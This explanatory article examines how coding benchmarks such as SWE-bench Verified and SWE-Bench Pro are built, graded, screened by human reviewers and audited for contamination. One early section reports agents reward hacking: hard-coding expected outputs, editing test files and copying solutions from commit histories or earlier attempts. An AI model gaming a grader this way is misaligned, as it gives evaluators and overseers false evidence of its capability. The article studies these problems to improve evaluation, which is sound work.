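# Designing coding benchmarks that are hard to game and can be trusted: the role of experienced developers and human review

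## What a coding benchmark is and what makes its scores believable

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of how well AI models write software. An audit had led the company to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were so badly worded or graded that a model's result did not reflect its ability. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the post announcing the decision, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers build specifically to test models, with better human oversight throughout. The company wrote that these benchmarks should be "hard to game, easy to trust" and should reflect a model's real capability or alignment.

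A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a usually automatic way of grading the answers. The main score is normally the share of tasks a model solves. Models now work on these tasks as coding agents, reading files, running commands and editing code in repeated steps until they submit a solution. A grader then determines whether the solution earns credit. The grader may be a set of tests, a list of rules, or a human or machine judge.

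### One bug from prompt to verdict

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) analyzed a typical task for the research group Epoch AI. SWE-bench Verified is an older benchmark of 500 fixes from twelve Python projects. The agent receives the text of a bug report and the repository (the project's collection of code) as it stood before the fix. It does not see the developers' fix or two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and should pass once the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass after the repair, so they catch repairs that break something else.

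Suppose a small library splits restaurant bills. It counts in cents, divides the total by the number of diners and discards the remainder. A user complains that when three people split 10.00, the shares add up to 9.99. That complaint becomes the prompt. The benchmark's makers save a copy of the repository from just before the bug was fixed. They package it with the right version of Python and everything else it needs, so that the environment starts the same way every time. The agent finds the function, reproduces the error, edits a few lines and submits.

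The benchmark then runs its hidden tests, which the agent has not seen. One splits 1,000 cents three ways and checks that the shares add up to 1,000. Another checks that 900 cents still gives 300 each. If both pass, the agent gets the point. The library's developers fixed the bug by handing out the spare cents one at a time, starting with the first diner. Their fix is the reference solution, often called the gold patch, and the benchmark's makers run the same tests on it to show that the task is solvable.

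An agent can easily get a wrong solution past this grader, even by accident. For example, it could add one cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder. This fix passes, but a bill of 11.00 leaves two spare cents, so the shares add up to only 10.99. Accepting a wrong solution is called a false acceptance. If the makers then required exactly 334, 333 and 333 for the first bill, the bad fix would still pass, and a correct one that gives the spare cent to the last diner would fail, even though the complaint didn't specify who should pay it. Rejecting a correct solution is called a false rejection. A better test would try many bills and check only that the shares add up to each bill.

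Researchers working on automatic program repair encountered this problem well before coding agents existed. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a plausible patch, which passes a particular set of tests, from a correct one, which does what the software is supposed to do. They cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' version. Comparing answers with the reference solution line by line would therefore mark many correct answers as wrong.

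### Gaming, trust and realism

A benchmark resists gaming if a model can get a high score only by doing the task. Contamination undermines this because the tasks or their solutions are in the model's training data, so the model can recall the bill-splitting fix instead of working it out. Wu and colleagues distinguish contamination from overfitting to tests, where a patch passes the checks used to accept it but fails elsewhere. Either problem can occur without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

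Answers can also leak during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the saved records of past changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar problem in the company's internal tests, where its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the history left by earlier attempts.

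An agent can reward hack, meaning it can earn a high score without doing the intended work, even when no answer has leaked. It could add a line that returns the right shares for 1,000 cents and three diners without fixing the bug, or it could edit the test file if the environment allows that. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could score 100% on the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer without solving a single task. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned nothing scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o. It scored this well because some requests were deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

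A trustworthy score must be repeatable as well as correctly graded. Agents vary from run to run, and Anthropic calculates that one with a 75% success rate will succeed in all of three attempts only about 42% of the time. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Brand and Denain measured DeepSeek R1-0528 at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. A score is hard to interpret without such details. Epoch AI discloses on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs 484 of the 500 tasks and that it substantially changed its scaffold in February 2026, so its newer results may not be comparable with earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested its set-up by reproducing a result that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench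 Pro* also documents the hardware. Outsiders can make such checks only if they can see the tasks, the grader and the records of what the agents did.

A realistic benchmark resembles real work in both its tasks and its standard for judging solutions. Developers often work from short, vague requests in large codebases, and their colleagues reject working code that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. A fix to bill-splitting code could pass every test and still annoy the maintainer (the developer who decides which changes to accept) because it pastes the same correction into four files.

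These properties conflict with each other. Outsiders can check a grader only if they can read it, but anything they can read may end up in the next model's training data. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, compromises by publishing 24 of 100 tasks and holding out the other 76. Realism also conflicts with correct grading. A vague request has many good answers, and a fixed test accepts only those its writer foresaw, so benchmark makers tend to spell everything out or pick tasks that were already clear. Brand and Denain point out that picking clear tasks leaves a biased sample of real work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark that uses short, natural requests, shows a 6,008-character SWE-Bench Pro prompt as an example of over-specification. Because its own requests are short, Snorkel needs a second agent to write tests that adapt to each submitted solution, and somebody then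 has to check that agent.

### What grading errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, $a$ the probability that the grader accepts a wrong solution and $b$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. The score that people see is then, on average,

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for language models that grade answers, and it holds for any grader that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose two models truly solve 50% and 60% of the tasks, and the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers ($a$) and rejects 20% of correct ones ($b$). The weaker model gets 40 points for correct work and 5 for wrong work, a score of 45%. The stronger gets 48 and 4, or 52%. The ten-point gap shrinks to seven because grading errors multiply every gap by $1-a-b$, here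 0.7. The number of tasks needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so this grader roughly doubles the number needed.

The errors cancel only when the true rate is $a/(a+b)$, one third in this case. Scores come out too high below that rate and too low above it, so a model that solves nothing scores 10% with this grader, and one that solves everything scores 80%. If the makers know both error rates, they can correct an observed score by subtracting $a$ and dividing by $1-a-b$. An observed 45% becomes 35/70, or the true rate of 50%. Running the same tasks again averages out chance variation in an agent's results, but it doesn't correct the grader's errors, because a test that accepts only 334, 333 and 333 is wrong every time.

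*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five of the patches that had passed, which cut the top agent's score from 78.80% to 62.20%. One in five is the share of *accepted* patches that were wrong, while the rate $a$ is the share of *wrong* patches that the grader accepted, which can be much larger. If the stronger tests are always right, the top agent's patches were wrong on 37.8% of all tasks, and the original tests accepted wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, so $a$ is about 44% for this agent. That estimate could be too high, because Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can also reject valid alternatives.

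False rejections are harder to notice because they look like a model failing. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on reviving defunct software with coding agents, lists 28 defects in its graders, including 24 false rejections and two false acceptances. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model. One defect surfaced when three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference solution, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that false acceptances can harm training, because developers who also use the grader to reward a model may reinforce outputs that should fail.

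So far the formula has assumed that the grader treats both models alike. Suppose instead that the stronger model often writes unusual but correct solutions, and that the grader rejects 35% of its good work while still rejecting 20% of the weaker model's. The stronger model now scores 43% and the weaker 45%, so the ranking is backwards. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that error rates can differ this much, though for biology questions and not for code. When one language model judged the answers of two others, the factor $1-a-b$ was about 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Applying one model's correction to both can then give a confident result that ranks them in the wrong order. Benchmark makers who want to rank models therefore need to check the grader on each model's solutions rather than rely on a single published error rate.

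### Where the tasks come from

Most of the best-known coding benchmarks use mined tasks, which their makers take from changes already made in public repositories. The bill-splitting task would be one of these. Mining takes little effort and yields hundreds of real problems, each with a fix that a maintainer has accepted. OpenAI objects that these changes were made for another purpose. A pull request, a proposed change that a developer submits for review, often follows a long discussion among people who know the project, so its description may omit things they all understood. Its tests were written to confirm one particular change and can be too strict for any other solution, and the fix itself is public.

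An authored task is a newly written problem whose solution has never appeared in public. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, a practising engineer writes a change request against a fixed version of a real project, along with a sealed reference solution and a grader made for that task. The author can make the prompt and the tests agree from the start. Writing these tasks takes expert time, so authored sets may well be small. The tasks are also not guaranteed to be realistic, since one written to be difficult and gradable may not resemble anything a colleague would ask for. The protection against contamination also fades once the makers publish the tasks.

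People can address different kinds of mistakes at different stages of a benchmark's life. The developer who writes a task decides what counts as solving it, and a reviewer can then catch what the developer takes for granted, such as who pays the leftover cent. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working independently should agree on whether a solution passes. In trial solving, a strong model or a person who has only the prompt attempts the task. If a frontier model fails all 100 attempts, Anthropic suspects that the task is faulty before it suspects that the model is incapable.

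People can also grade solutions themselves or write the criteria for a machine judge. This helps with qualities that tests miss, but it is slow and expensive. After release, auditors read the agents' records to look for unfair failures. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After the company fixed the faults and loosened the scaffold, the score rose to 95%. The last decision is when to retire a benchmark. One reason to do so is saturation, when the top models all score too high for the results to separate them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave two other reasons, flawed tests and contamination. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed".

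### Why laboratories need the scores to be right

OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release models and when rating their dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called autonomous software engineering a key component of the framework's Medium risk level for model autonomy at the time. The category that matters most for coding today is AI self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold and described safeguards fitted to each model's capabilities. By November, the company had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations used to assess that threshold.

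A public coding benchmark is at most one input to such a rating, but it still matters whether the benchmark tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. False acceptance is probably worse for a company choosing a coding tool, because the company pays for work that turns out to be wrong. In a safety rating, false rejection is more worrying, because a model that looks weaker than it is may be rated below a threshold it has already crossed and released with fewer safeguards than it needs.

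## SWE-bench Verified: developers screen existing tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of SWE-bench, an older benchmark whose makers collected its tasks with very little human work. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted problems that were more realistic than the short exercises then in use but that a computer could still grade. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the candidate if it ran without errors and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, the average issue was 195 words long, and the best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the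 tasks.

Building the graders took Jimenez and colleagues little work, because they reused the tests that each developer had submitted with the fix. They expected models to find their own solutions and counted this freedom among the benchmark's strengths. But the developers had written the tests with only their own fix in mind. About 60% of the tasks had just one fail-to-pass test, so one arbitrary detail in that test could make a correct solution fail.

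A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn illustrates the problem. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they were missing something. The obvious fix is to make the option work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out, in a discussion that the agent never sees. Their test therefore checks for a deprecation warning with exact wording, including the version numbers.

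### Three reviewers for each task

In 2024 OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track dangerous capabilities and suspected that faults like this one made models look weaker than they were. Working with the SWE-bench team, it had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and turned them into a test that every reviewer had to pass. Reviewers did not have to know a project beforehand, but they got time to study it. Three reviewers judged each task independently.

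OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contains the questions reviewers answered. Reviewers judged the issue text without the discussion below it or any linked pages, because the agent would see neither. They imagined an experienced engineer who could not ask for clarification, and rated the text 0 (clear), 1 (some gaps, but a sensible reading exists), 2 (vague) or 3 (almost impossible to understand). Next they studied the reference solution and the tests, and rated, also from 0 to 3, whether the tests would pass every reasonable solution. They had to explain both ratings in writing. They also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem and rated their own confidence.

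The instructions warned that tests written for one solution often depend on a function name, variable name or error message that does not appear in the issue. However, the questionnaire had no question about whether a wrong solution could pass, so reviewers could report that weakness only under "other major issues". The screening therefore targeted tests that reject correct solutions and mostly overlooked tests that accept wrong ones. This helps explain why Yu and colleagues could later reject so many accepted patches by strengthening the tests.

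OpenAI used the harshest of the three reviewers' ratings on each question. It removed a task if any reviewer gave a 2 or 3 on either question or if the task had any other major problem. At least one reviewer objected to the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks in total. Because the two shares add up to 99.4%, at least 31% of all tasks must have drawn both objections. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them. It included as many as it could of the tasks that would take over an hour and picked the rest at random.

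### How far the reviewers disagreed

OpenAI published the individual labels, so other researchers could check them. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a team at Zhejiang University kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed, after reducing each rating to acceptable or unacceptable. The team's counts imply this breakdown of the 1,699 tasks:

| Reviewers who objected | To the issue text | To the tests |
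|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 (61.7%) | 660 (38.8%) |
| One or two | 589 (34.7%) | 718 (42.3%) |
| All three | 61 (3.6%) | 321 (18.9%) |

Because the reviewers were so divided, the outcome in most cases depended on how OpenAI combined their ratings. OpenAI removed 650 tasks for vague wording, but it would have removed only 61 for that reason if it had required all three reviewers to object.

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured the same disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

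$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among reviewers and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The usual minimum for trusting a set of labels is about 0.67. The reviewers' alpha was 0.41 for the tests and either 0.24 or 0.21 for the issue text (the paper gives both figures). The counts above show why the second number is so low. Two reviewers of the same task disagreed about its wording roughly 23% of the time, which sounds tolerable. But reviewers called most issues clear, so even random labels in the same proportions would have clashed only about 30% of the time.

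Oliva and colleagues also tried the procedure. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 880 hours on 840 tasks from another collection, using OpenAI's scales and meeting at least weekly to discuss conflicts. Their agreement was below the minimum in all seven weeks. Agreement on tests was highest in a week when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed at length, and it fell to chance level in a week with an unfamiliar project. The team concluded that large-scale screening is impractical without developers who actively contribute to each project. OpenAI's reviewers were mostly outsiders too, so some of their disagreement probably came from not knowing what regular contributors to a project would take for granted.

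The screening more than doubled GPT-4o's score with the best available scaffold, from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise came from easier tasks, because the share that would take an engineer over an hour fell from about 22% to under 10%. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if reviewers were removing impossible tasks at every difficulty level.

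The same figures show that the reviewers removed some solvable tasks. If every discarded task had been impossible, GPT-4o's score should have risen to about 50%, because it would have had the same number of successes on less than a third of the tasks. Its score of 33.2% on the remaining 31.7% of tasks accounts for only 10.5 of the original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must have come from discarded tasks, so GPT-4o passed roughly 8% of those. OpenAI had expected its rule to remove too many tasks, and accepted losing good ones to have more confidence in the rest.

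### The flaws that got through

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any issue that one of them reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

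In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. One of these tasks is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer created but the issue never mentions. An agent that does the same job under another name fails with an import error. In 26 tasks the tests were too wide. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues in one pull request. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three. The last seven tasks had other faults.

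The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and strong models keep failing broken tasks, so the sample was bound to contain many of them. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, are flawed. The true share could be higher, because a task that o3 solved every time may still have tests that accept wrong solutions.

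Brand and Denain had arrived at a lower figure in June 2025. Of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, they examined 40 and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They judged strictly to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above it. Part of the difference may come from the number of reviewers, since OpenAI rechecked a task if any one of six or more engineers reported a problem. Brand and Denain also examined only tasks that all five systems had failed, which left out any flawed task that a system had passed by luck or from memory.

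It is odd that the pyreverse task survived the 2024 screening. A function name that appears in the tests but not in the issue is one of the faults that the instructions told reviewers to look for, and all three let it through. Some misses are inevitable, and the published labels allow a rough estimate of how many to expect. Suppose that all unfair tests are equally easy to spot, that each reviewer spots one with probability $d$ independently of the others, and that there are no false alarms. Of the tasks whose tests drew any objection, about 31% drew three. This fits $d = 2/3$:

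$$\frac{d^3}{1-(1-d)^3} = \frac{8/27}{26/27} \approx 0.31.$$

All three reviewers would then miss one unfair test in 27, or about 40 tasks, which is 6% of the 660 whose tests nobody objected to. The February audit found tests that were too narrow or too wide in at least 15% of SWE-bench Verified, so the reviewers' misses were probably not independent. Some flaws are hard for anyone to see while reading a test next to the fix it came with, and a fourth reader of the same material would often have missed them too.

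The Zhejiang team's work supports the same conclusion. Two of its members reviewed the 660 tasks and dropped 148, either because a test required an exact error message that the issue did not give or because the two could not agree. If the dropped tasks are spread evenly across the 660, more than 100 of them are in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's second group of engineers had more reviewers per task, but it also had the advantage of starting with tasks that a capable model could not reliably pass.

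### Fixes in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own results, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. That would be unfair to a model working only from the issue, but GPT-5.2 drew on knowledge of later releases, noting in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

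Top scores suggest that this happened more widely. In the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, put the leading result at 93.9% in April 2026. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. A model at 93.9% must have passed at least 50 of them. Some of the flawed tasks are just hard, and a model can pass them by correctly guessing a name or a message. A model that has seen the fix can pass without guessing, and the score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

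OpenAI looked for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's issue, reference solution and tests, and it could reword its prompts and supply the opening words of a reply. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each answer contained. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff read the examples the company published.

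All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing. Gemini received only a task's identifier, which consists of Django's name and a number. It described the bug and gave the correct change to two patterns that validate usernames, including the line numbers. It could not have worked this out from the prompt. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of an issue title about not querying the database in a login function when the username is missing. It produced the right two-line check, including a condition about passwords that was not in the title, but put it a few lines too early, where it would reject users who log in with something other than the standard username field, such as an email address. Claude quoted four lines and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so any agent working on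 the task would see them in the code anyway.

If a model can reproduce a fix, the fix or text quoting it was very likely in its training data. But the model might have solved the task without that exposure, and it may not use the memorized fix when it works as an agent. Failing to extract a fix doesn't rule out contamination, because even memorizing which file to edit may help the model. OpenAI's probes found contamination in every model tested, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the extent of the contamination is unclear.

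Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to measure memorization by comparing results on SWE-bench Verified with results on other projects. They gave ten models an issue and the project's name, without any code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while they report at most 53% for popular projects outside SWE-bench. The gap remained after they removed issues that mention file paths. In another test, they showed models the code just before a change and asked them to continue it. Depending on the model, the output exactly matched at least one changed passage in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks.

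Some of the gap in file-naming results between SWE-bench Verified tasks and unscreened ones may come from the screening itself. Reviewers selected the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. Exact copying is stronger evidence of memorization, though a short, conventional change can match the original by chance.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) later avoided this problem by testing models on the same tasks before and after disguising each project. They kept the code's behaviour the same but reworded the issue, renamed files and functions throughout, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code around the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. Three models scored 6.0 to 11.2 points lower on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified. A fourth scored 14.4 points lower on the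 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

New names might lower scores by making code harder to follow, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. Its score was 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This only weakly supports the memory explanation, because the model solved just 19 of the tasks. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The experiment also cannot separate memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with Django, which an experienced developer would have too. In one case, the disguise raised the number of steps an agent needed from 37 to 217, but the agent still produced the same patch.

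Evaluators can stop a model from looking up the answer during a run. Epoch AI, for example, blocks network access and deletes the project history that follows each issue. Neither measure removes what the model learned in training.

### What one round of screening could do

The screening worked in 2024 because it removed many tasks that no model could fairly have been expected to solve, and because the remaining flaws did little harm while scores were low. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks, and at most 82 of those failures could be due to the flaws that the later audit found. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and the same 82 tasks could account for most of those failures. The number of flawed tasks had not changed, but they had come to account for a large part of the remaining difference between leading models.

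Contamination also got worse with time. Half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier, and OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. Jimenez and colleagues had made their collection process easy to repeat so that they could test models on issues newer than the models' training data, but SWE-bench Verified stayed fixed at 500 tasks. Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling took about 2,265 engineer hours, or four and a half for every task that OpenAI kept, and each new batch would have taken about as long. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes an automatic process that keeps tasks recent but does without human reviewers. It first yielded 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, with monthly additions planned. Other teams kept human reviewers and modelled their screening on OpenAI's. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) retained 1,632 of 2,456 candidates in this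 way, and *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) retained 407 of 541.

Reviewers who can only accept or delete a task are also limited to the tasks that mining produced. OpenAI's developers could not add a missing sentence to an issue or loosen a test that required a particular name, so they deleted the task. The remaining set was narrower than the original. Brand and Denain point out that about 90% of the surviving fixes would take an experienced engineer less than an hour and that nearly half come from Django. The reviewers also could not decide what counted as a good solution beyond passing the tests, a question that METR (2026) later put to the projects' own maintainers.

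OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It wanted experts to write new tasks privately. Until such benchmarks were ready, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

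## SWE-Bench Pro: an audit by engineers and agents, then a repair

Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training and testing AI models, built SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. They took each task from a pair of consecutive commits in which the later one fixed a bug or added a feature and included new tests. They left out trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

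The team tried to limit contamination through its choice of projects. It published 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, held out 858 from another 12, and kept private 276 tasks based on code from 18 startups. The open-source projects carry copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the licences to keep the code out of commercial training data. But the licences are only a legal barrier, and a crawler or a coding agent can still find the fixes on the public web.

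Scale's experts rewrote the prompts instead of deleting vague tasks as OpenAI had. Each new prompt had a problem statement in the style of a bug report, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface section naming the functions and classes that the tests call. The experts based the requirements on the tests, so if a hidden test checked for an exact error message, the requirements had to contain that message, though not the code that produces it. Engineers also built the environments by hand, and reviewers dropped tests that were too broad or had nothing to do with the prompt.

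When agents were given only the problem statement, without the extra text, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections, because agents without the extra text choose names and formats that the tests don't accept. The requirements also help an agent plan the change, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, scores now depended on how accurately someone had described the tests in the extra text.

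### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI reported that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. The models did improve quickly, but the two figures come from different set-ups. Deng and colleagues list 23.3% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits. It scores 41.8% on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, which allows 250 turns and sets no cost limit. R&D World (2026) reported that the 80.3% is Claude Mythos 5's score from Anthropic's own system card. The top score on Scale's leaderboard is 61.5%. Starting from 41.8% instead of 23.3% would shrink the rise from 57 points to about 39.

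### Two reviews of the same 286 tasks

OpenAI's audit began with an automatic filter that examined each task's prompt, its tests and models' past attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these 286 reviewed in two ways.

In one review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task in its working environment. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how models had failed. This access matters because a prompt that looks incomplete may be clear to anyone who sees how the project handles similar cases. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. This review marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken.

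In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI first trained them on the benchmark's goals, the kinds of flaw to look for and the edge cases. Each engineer judged the task from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the filter's analysis or the records of models' attempts. They labelled each flaw, rated its severity and passed disagreements on for further review. They marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

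OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds, and the bill-splitting task can illustrate all of them:

| Flaw | What is wrong | In the bill-splitting task | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce a detail of one implementation that the prompt leaves open | The tests accept only 334, 333 and 333 | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | The tests also check a tip calculator that the complaint never mentions | False rejection |
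| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of what the prompt requests | The tests check only a bill of 10.00 | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | The prompt gives the spare cent to the last diner, but the tests give it to the first | False rejection |

OpenAI's main example is a contradiction in a task from Open Library, a website that catalogues books. The agent has to write a method that turns an entry in a table of contents into a line of text, with vertical bars around the title. The prompt specifies the format down to individual spaces, and its example for a top-level entry is `␣| Chapter 1 | 1`, where ␣ marks a leading space. But the hidden test requires two leading spaces, as in `␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1`. An agent that follows the prompt exactly therefore fails, while one that remembers the original code passes.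 Web pages usually display two spaces in a row as one, which may be why the prompt's writer missed the difference.

This kind of mistake was less likely in SWE-bench Verified, where nobody had tried to describe the tests in the prompt. Scale's writers filled gaps in the original reports, and the text they added could introduce new errors.

### Where people and agents disagreed

The engineers called 87% of the flagged tasks broken, compared with 70% for the agent review. The engineers also gave a task several labels more often. When the agents had assigned a kind of flaw, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The biggest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem in 9.4% of the public tasks (about 69) and the agent review in only 4.1% (about 30).

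That difference may arise because a test that is too strict usually leaves rejected solutions for an agent to investigate. When a test is too weak, the attempts pass, so the reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass too.

OpenAI concluded that its agents had been conservative, but the engineers may also have been too severe. They started from the prompt, tests and reference solution, and a reviewer who doesn't study the rest of the project can mistake an ordinary gap for an unfair one. They also saw only tasks that a filter had flagged. OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in tasks that the filter had cleared. Including them would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken and how many flaws the filter had missed. OpenAI also didn't report how often the five engineers agreed with each other, which had been the weak point of its 2024 screening.

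Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any broken ones that the filter missed. If one in ten of those 445 tasks is broken, the total rises by six percentage points. Two later audits of all 731 tasks suggest that the filter missed some, though both relied on models and used different definitions of "broken".

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models read each task's prompt and tests and judge whether some reasonable, correct solution would fail. Both models flagged 258 tasks, or 35%, even though the question covered only tests that demand too much. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a model scored each task's tests from 0 to 100 for strength, relevance and freedom from implementation details. Only 461 tasks reached the threshold of 80, so 37% fell short.

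The 35% figure is uncertain because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could measure false alarms only on SWE-bench Verified, where the rate was 4%. The two judges also missed some flawed tasks, flagging 35 of 45 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests earlier reviewers had found too narrow. If the false alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro is also 4%, correcting for both kinds of error gives a true share of about 42%. If it is 18%, the rate of the less careful judge working alone, the true share is about 29%. A flagged task also isn't necessarily broken in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, the judges flagged four supposedly sound tasks because the tests required one of several valid choices, but nearly every top agent made that choice.

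### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which corresponds to 587 tasks. It must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks on the agent review's list, even if it solved every task outside that list. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 of 249.

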